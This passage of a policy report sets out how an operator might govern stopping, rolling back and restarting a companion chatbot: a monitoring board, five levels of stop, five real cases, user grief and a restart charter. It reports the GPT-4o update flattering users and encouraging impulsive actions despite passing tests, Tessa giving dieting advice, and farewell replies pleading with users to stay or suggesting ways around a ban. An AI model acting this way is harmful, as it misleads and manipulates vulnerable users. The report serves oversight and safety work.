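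Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and none specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. Twelve US states have companion chatbot laws, but none requires an operator to end a conversation. China's rules for humanlike companion services, in force since July 2026, come closest to what a chatbot operator needs. Under these rules, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit functions or stop the service, and store the records. It must also notify users before a service ends.

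### Who can order a stop

In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station. Perez reports that riders passed the man for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, though any of them could have. He died ten days later. A chatbot operator could have the same problem if every employee may raise the alarm but none has the job of acting on it. The operator should keep one trained safety lead on duty at all hours, with authority to impose any temporary stop without asking a manager, and should never penalise anyone for a stop made in good faith.

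The duty lead can act within minutes but should not decide alone whether a stop lasts for weeks. A monitoring board is better suited to that decision. Its members should include clinicians who can judge transcripts, a statistician who can judge rates, an engineer who knows what a language model can and cannot do, and people who have relied on a companion chatbot during a crisis. The last group would notice harms from a stop that the others might miss.

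The operator has to pay the board, since nobody else will. It can limit its influence over the board by paying members a fixed fee, barring them from owning its shares, and letting an outside body, such as a university, fill vacancies. If the operator chose every replacement, it could gradually assemble a friendlier board.

Members also need direct access to the safety records. If company staff prepared every chart, they could conceal a bad result by leaving it out. The board's statistician should be able to compare versions independently, and its clinicians should be able to draw their own samples of transcripts with the names removed. As in a clinical trial, company staff should leave before the board discusses which version is doing worse. The board has to meet often because the product changes about once a month. If it met twice a year, it would review about six versions at a time, most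 of them already replaced.

A harder question is whether the board's decisions should bind the operator. Trial boards usually only make recommendations, but ethics committees and regulators back them. A chatbot operator that ignored its board would usually answer to nobody. But a binding decision to withdraw the chatbot could hurt users if it were mistaken.

A reasonable compromise is to make the board's decision binding when a mistake would be easy to reverse. The board could order the operator to restrict the system or return to an earlier version for a limited period. It could only recommend full withdrawal, but the operator would have to publish its reasons for refusing. Restarting should require the board's consent, because the commercial pressure to restart grows with each day offline. Perez proposes that government stop orders expire unless renewed, and that they state the conditions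 for restarting and who can certify that those conditions are met. Those features would suit the board's orders too.

Some AI companies already have committees with part of this role. In September 2024, OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a model's release. In October 2025, it appointed an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which advises the company but doesn't make its decisions. Woebot's safety committee included an outside doctor. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the proposed board would have no company directors, and unlike the expert council, it would have power over a product already in use.

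Published company policies are usually vague about such powers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. These policies cover catastrophic risks rather than harm to individual users, and companies may do more than they promise. But an outsider could not use a phrase like "may consider" to show that a company had broken a commitment.

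### Five levels of stop

| Level | What changes | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature or topic | The chatbot gives only scripted replies about medication, for example | The fault is confined to one subject | Users may raise the subject in words the filter misses |
| 2. Memory | The chatbot stops using past conversations | Harm builds up over days or weeks | It also loses earlier warning signs, and users may feel forgotten |
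| 3. User group | Under-18s lose open-ended chat | The danger falls mainly on one group | Some give a false age, and others lose support |
| 4. Earlier version | The previous model and instructions return | The fault began with an update | Old faults return too |
| 5. Full withdrawal | Open-ended chat ends for everyone, but crisis details stay online | No smaller stop removes the danger | Everyone loses support, and some move to other products |

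The duty lead should choose the smallest stop that removes the danger, or a larger one while the cause is unknown. Sometimes one level of stop is not enough. In the case of the 41-year-old man, the previous version also gave the dangerous advice in some replays, so an operator that went back to it would have to keep its restriction on replies about medical care. The operator would also need to check the memories stored since September, because the previous version would read them.

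An operator can return to an earlier version only if that version is still available. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI offered developers the later version of its GPT-4o model under a name that always pointed to the latest update, then removed it in February 2026 without providing a fixed copy. An operator whose chatbot ran on that version could not have gone back to it. The invented operator licenses its model, so its contract should require the developer to keep the previous version running for several months.

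The operator also needs to know how long each stop takes. In its Responsible AI Standard, which Perez includes in the survey, Microsoft asks developers to record how long a rollback or feature shutdown takes to reach every endpoint. Timing a practice run would be better than estimating.

The classifier is not accurate enough to exclude people who show signs of risk, though doing so may seem fairer than excluding an age group. Most of the people it shut out would have been flagged by mistake, and the rest would lose the chatbot during a crisis.

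### Five real cases

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, May 2023 | Screenshots of weight-loss advice | The charity that offered it | Under 24 hours, but seven months after an earlier complaint | Offline "until further notice" |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | User feedback and internal signals | OpenAI | Three days from full release to the start of the rollback | The previous version returned |
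| Character.AI, November 2025 | News reports and regulators' questions, according to the company | Character.AI | 13 months after a wrongful-death lawsuit | Videos and stories replaced open-ended chat for under-18s |
| GPT-4o retirement, February 2026 | Low use and newer models | OpenAI | 15 days' notice | Some business customers kept access until April |
| Astra, August 2026 | A possible critical level of cyberattack capability | OpenAI | None for users, who did not yet have it | Development continued under tighter security |

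Tessa was a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered it, and the company Cass ran it. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), researchers had tested a version that could give only prewritten replies. Cass added generative AI in 2022. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it about the change.

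NEDA acted quickly on the screenshots from Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder herself. But Cass had dealt with two earlier complaints, in October 2022 and early 2023, by correcting the individual replies. Neither seems to have led anyone to ask whether the whole chatbot was still safe. Cass and the researchers who built Tessa also disagreed about where the first bad reply came from. With a version record and a rule requiring new tests for any major change, NEDA and Cass might have found the problem before Maxwell did.

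OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that some expert testers felt before release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. The company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. They changed its instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

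An operator could follow the same sequence, making a quick partial fix and then a slower full one. Speed matters at ChatGPT's scale, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives as 500 million weekly users. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user ratings are good.

Character.AI acted much more slowly. The family of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, sued the company in October 2024. The company introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, Fortune (2025) reported that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, after first limiting them to two hours a day and then lowering the limit. The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users, or about 2 million people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

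Futurism pointed out that Character.AI's announcement cited no internal safety research, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company's own data showed harm or what evidence would lead it to readmit teenagers. Enforcement is also uncertain. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in by giving false ages.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o as a product decision and gave no safety reason (OpenAI, 2026). The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It had first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it after users protested. The second time, it gave users notice and offered a newer model that it had adjusted in response to their complaints.

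In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model it was still developing. According to Perez, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattack capability. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, where development continued. A hold before release disrupts users least, because it exposes none of them to the model and takes nothing away from them. But it works only for faults that the tests can find, and the flattering GPT-4o update had passed its tests.

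### What users lose

The best evidence that stopping can hurt people comes from their online posts. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts by people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared, or who had given them up. Some described grieving as if someone had died. Several users called Character.AI's ban on minors "absolute hell". After OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, one user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) regretted not getting to say goodbye.

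People who thought the loss was reversible tended to keep trying to repair it. One user repeatedly loaded saved conversations into a chatbot, knowing the companion would "glitch, and die again". People who saw the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on, and those who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure most easily. This contrast may be weaker than it sounds, because the paper's summary lists repeated repair attempts as a common response in every pattern it identifies.

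A new version does not necessarily make up for the loss of the old one. Wu analysed 61,846 posts from a campaign to keep GPT-4o and found that users missed the relationship and also doubted whether the replacement was adequate. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), users of companion chatbots accepted limits on sexual content for minors but objected to losing emotional and creative support as well.

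These studies show that the distress is real, but not how common or severe it is. The people in them chose to post, and many were campaigning. Nobody measured their symptoms before and after, and people who slept better without the chatbot had less reason to write about it. Grief also doesn't show that a chatbot was good for someone, since people can miss things that harm them.

Users may also move to a more dangerous product. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote people who rebuilt their companions on Gemini or Kindroid, and *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes others who tried to transfer theirs to GPT-5. Suppose the companion chatbot contributes to 20 serious adverse events a week, and half its users move to a rival after a full withdrawal. If the rival is equally dangerous, it will contribute to 10 events among them. If it is three times as dangerous, it will contribute to 30, and the withdrawal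 will have made things worse. Ignoring any crises the chatbot prevents, a withdrawal reduces the total only if

share of users who move × rival's risk relative to the old product < 1

Nobody has measured either number for a companion chatbot. The relative risk could be large, since the rate of harmful responses varied widely between models in tests by Stamatis and colleagues.

This argument supports smaller stops, though an operator could misuse it to keep almost any product online. Smaller stops keep people in a product whose faults the operator knows and can repair. In the earlier example, the chatbot contributed to 20 suicides a year and helped to prevent 30. Withdrawing it would mean ten more deaths a year than now, while a restriction that halved the harm without reducing the benefit would mean ten fewer.

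### Warning, tapering and referring

If a fault is dangerous, the operator should switch off the dangerous part at once, without a farewell period, and withdraw the rest gradually if that is safe. If none of the open-ended chat is safe, the operator can still give users the short script that clinicians wrote for conversation pauses, along with crisis contact details for their country.

When withdrawals were not urgent, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice and Character.AI gave 27, but no study has tested which is better. A companion chatbot could phase out use by allowing two hours a day in the first week, one in the second and half an hour in the third. A user who talks to it for six hours a day would immediately lose two-thirds of that time, so the heaviest users need a smaller first reduction and a call from a person.

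The notice should state what is ending, when, and whether it might return. If the operator has not decided, the notice should give a date for the decision, because uncertainty seems to keep people trying to repair the loss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed sample screens in which a companion helps the user review what they have learned and encourages them to contact friends. They have not tested whether the screens help. Clinicians should write the chatbot's parting messages, and engineers should block any reply that contains pleas to stay or suggestions for getting around the ban. Users should be able to download their conversations, though some will use them to rebuild the companion elsewhere.

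When NEDA took its chatbot Tessa offline, it was also closing its telephone helpline after more than 20 years, so people lost the helpline and its promoted alternative at about the same time. Before a planned withdrawal, the companion chatbot's operator should confirm that the services it refers people to are open and can take more people. If staff also spent half an hour with each of the 2,700 people whom the classifier correctly flags in a week, this would take 1,350 hours, or 45 extra staff at 30 hours each.

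The operator should keep counting adverse events after the stop. Its definition already covers the 30 days after a user's last conversation, so it includes a crisis that follows the loss of the chatbot within that time. When there is no urgent danger, the operator could also choose half its users at random to lose access two weeks before the rest, then survey both halves. Everyone would lose the chatbot anyway, and the comparison would give the first good estimate of how losing it affects people.

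### When to restart

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned in stages after a stop, though the concern was misuse rather than harm to its users. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, citing a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. According to Perez, the company then trained a classifier to block that method, and access returned gradually, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July.

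The companion chatbot's operator could require five things before a restart:

- Engineers can reproduce the fault and explain which change caused it.
- The corrected version passes replays of the original conversation and of new variations, written by people who did not build the fix.
- Tests for other dangers show no deterioration.
- The classifiers, the review queue and the link to the crisis line all work.
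- The monitoring board agrees, and has written down what would trigger another stop.

Too few replays can miss a dangerous failure rate. By the rule of three, no failures in 300 varied replays would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1%. If 10,000 users a week asked about medical care, that could mean 100 dangerous replies a week. No failures in 3,000 replays would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1%, or ten dangerous replies a week.

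The operator should then restart with 20,000 randomly chosen users for a week and 200,000 for the next four weeks before reopening to everyone. These stages limit how many people a failed fix can reach, but they are too small to test for rare events. At the normal rate of two confirmed grave failures a week among 2 million users, staff would expect 0.02 failures in the first stage and 0.8 in the second, so a count of zero would not show that the fix had worked. Clinicians should read a sample of conversations at each stage, and statisticians should compare more common events, as they would for any new version.

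The stopping score should restart at zero with the same expected rate as before. If staff recalculated the rate and included the failures that led to the stop, they would be treating the fault as normal.

### A one-page charter for the companion chatbot

1. The monitoring board protects users from harm, including harm caused by a stop.
2. It has seven members: two mental health clinicians, one of whom treats children, a statistician, a language model engineer, a privacy lawyer and two people who have relied on a companion chatbot in a crisis.
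3. A partner university appoints members for a single three-year term, and only the university can remove them. Members hold no shares in the operator, its model's developer or a competitor, and the operator publishes their fees.
4. Members can see all safety records, event counts for each version, and transcripts without names. They can hire outside analysts at the operator's expense.
5. The board meets every month, and within 24 hours of any stop or any event that requires a formal review. Five members make a quorum, including a clinician and the statistician.
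6. The safety lead on duty can impose any stop for up to 72 hours and must tell the board's chair within one hour.
7. The board can order a stop at levels 1 to 4 for up to 14 days and can renew it if the evidence still supports it.
8. The board can recommend full withdrawal. The chief executive must accept within 48 hours or publish the reasons for refusing.
9. Every order states the fault, the evidence, the users affected and the conditions for restarting.
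10. The operator restarts only after a majority of the board agrees that it has met those conditions. If it has not met them within 60 days, it tells users whether the withdrawal is permanent.
11. The operator publishes every order, recommendation and refusal within 30 days, without personal information.
12. Twice a year, the operator practises a rollback and a full withdrawal on a test system and publishes how long each took.
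13. Changes to this charter need five votes from the board and take effect after 90 days, so that nobody can weaken it during a crisis.
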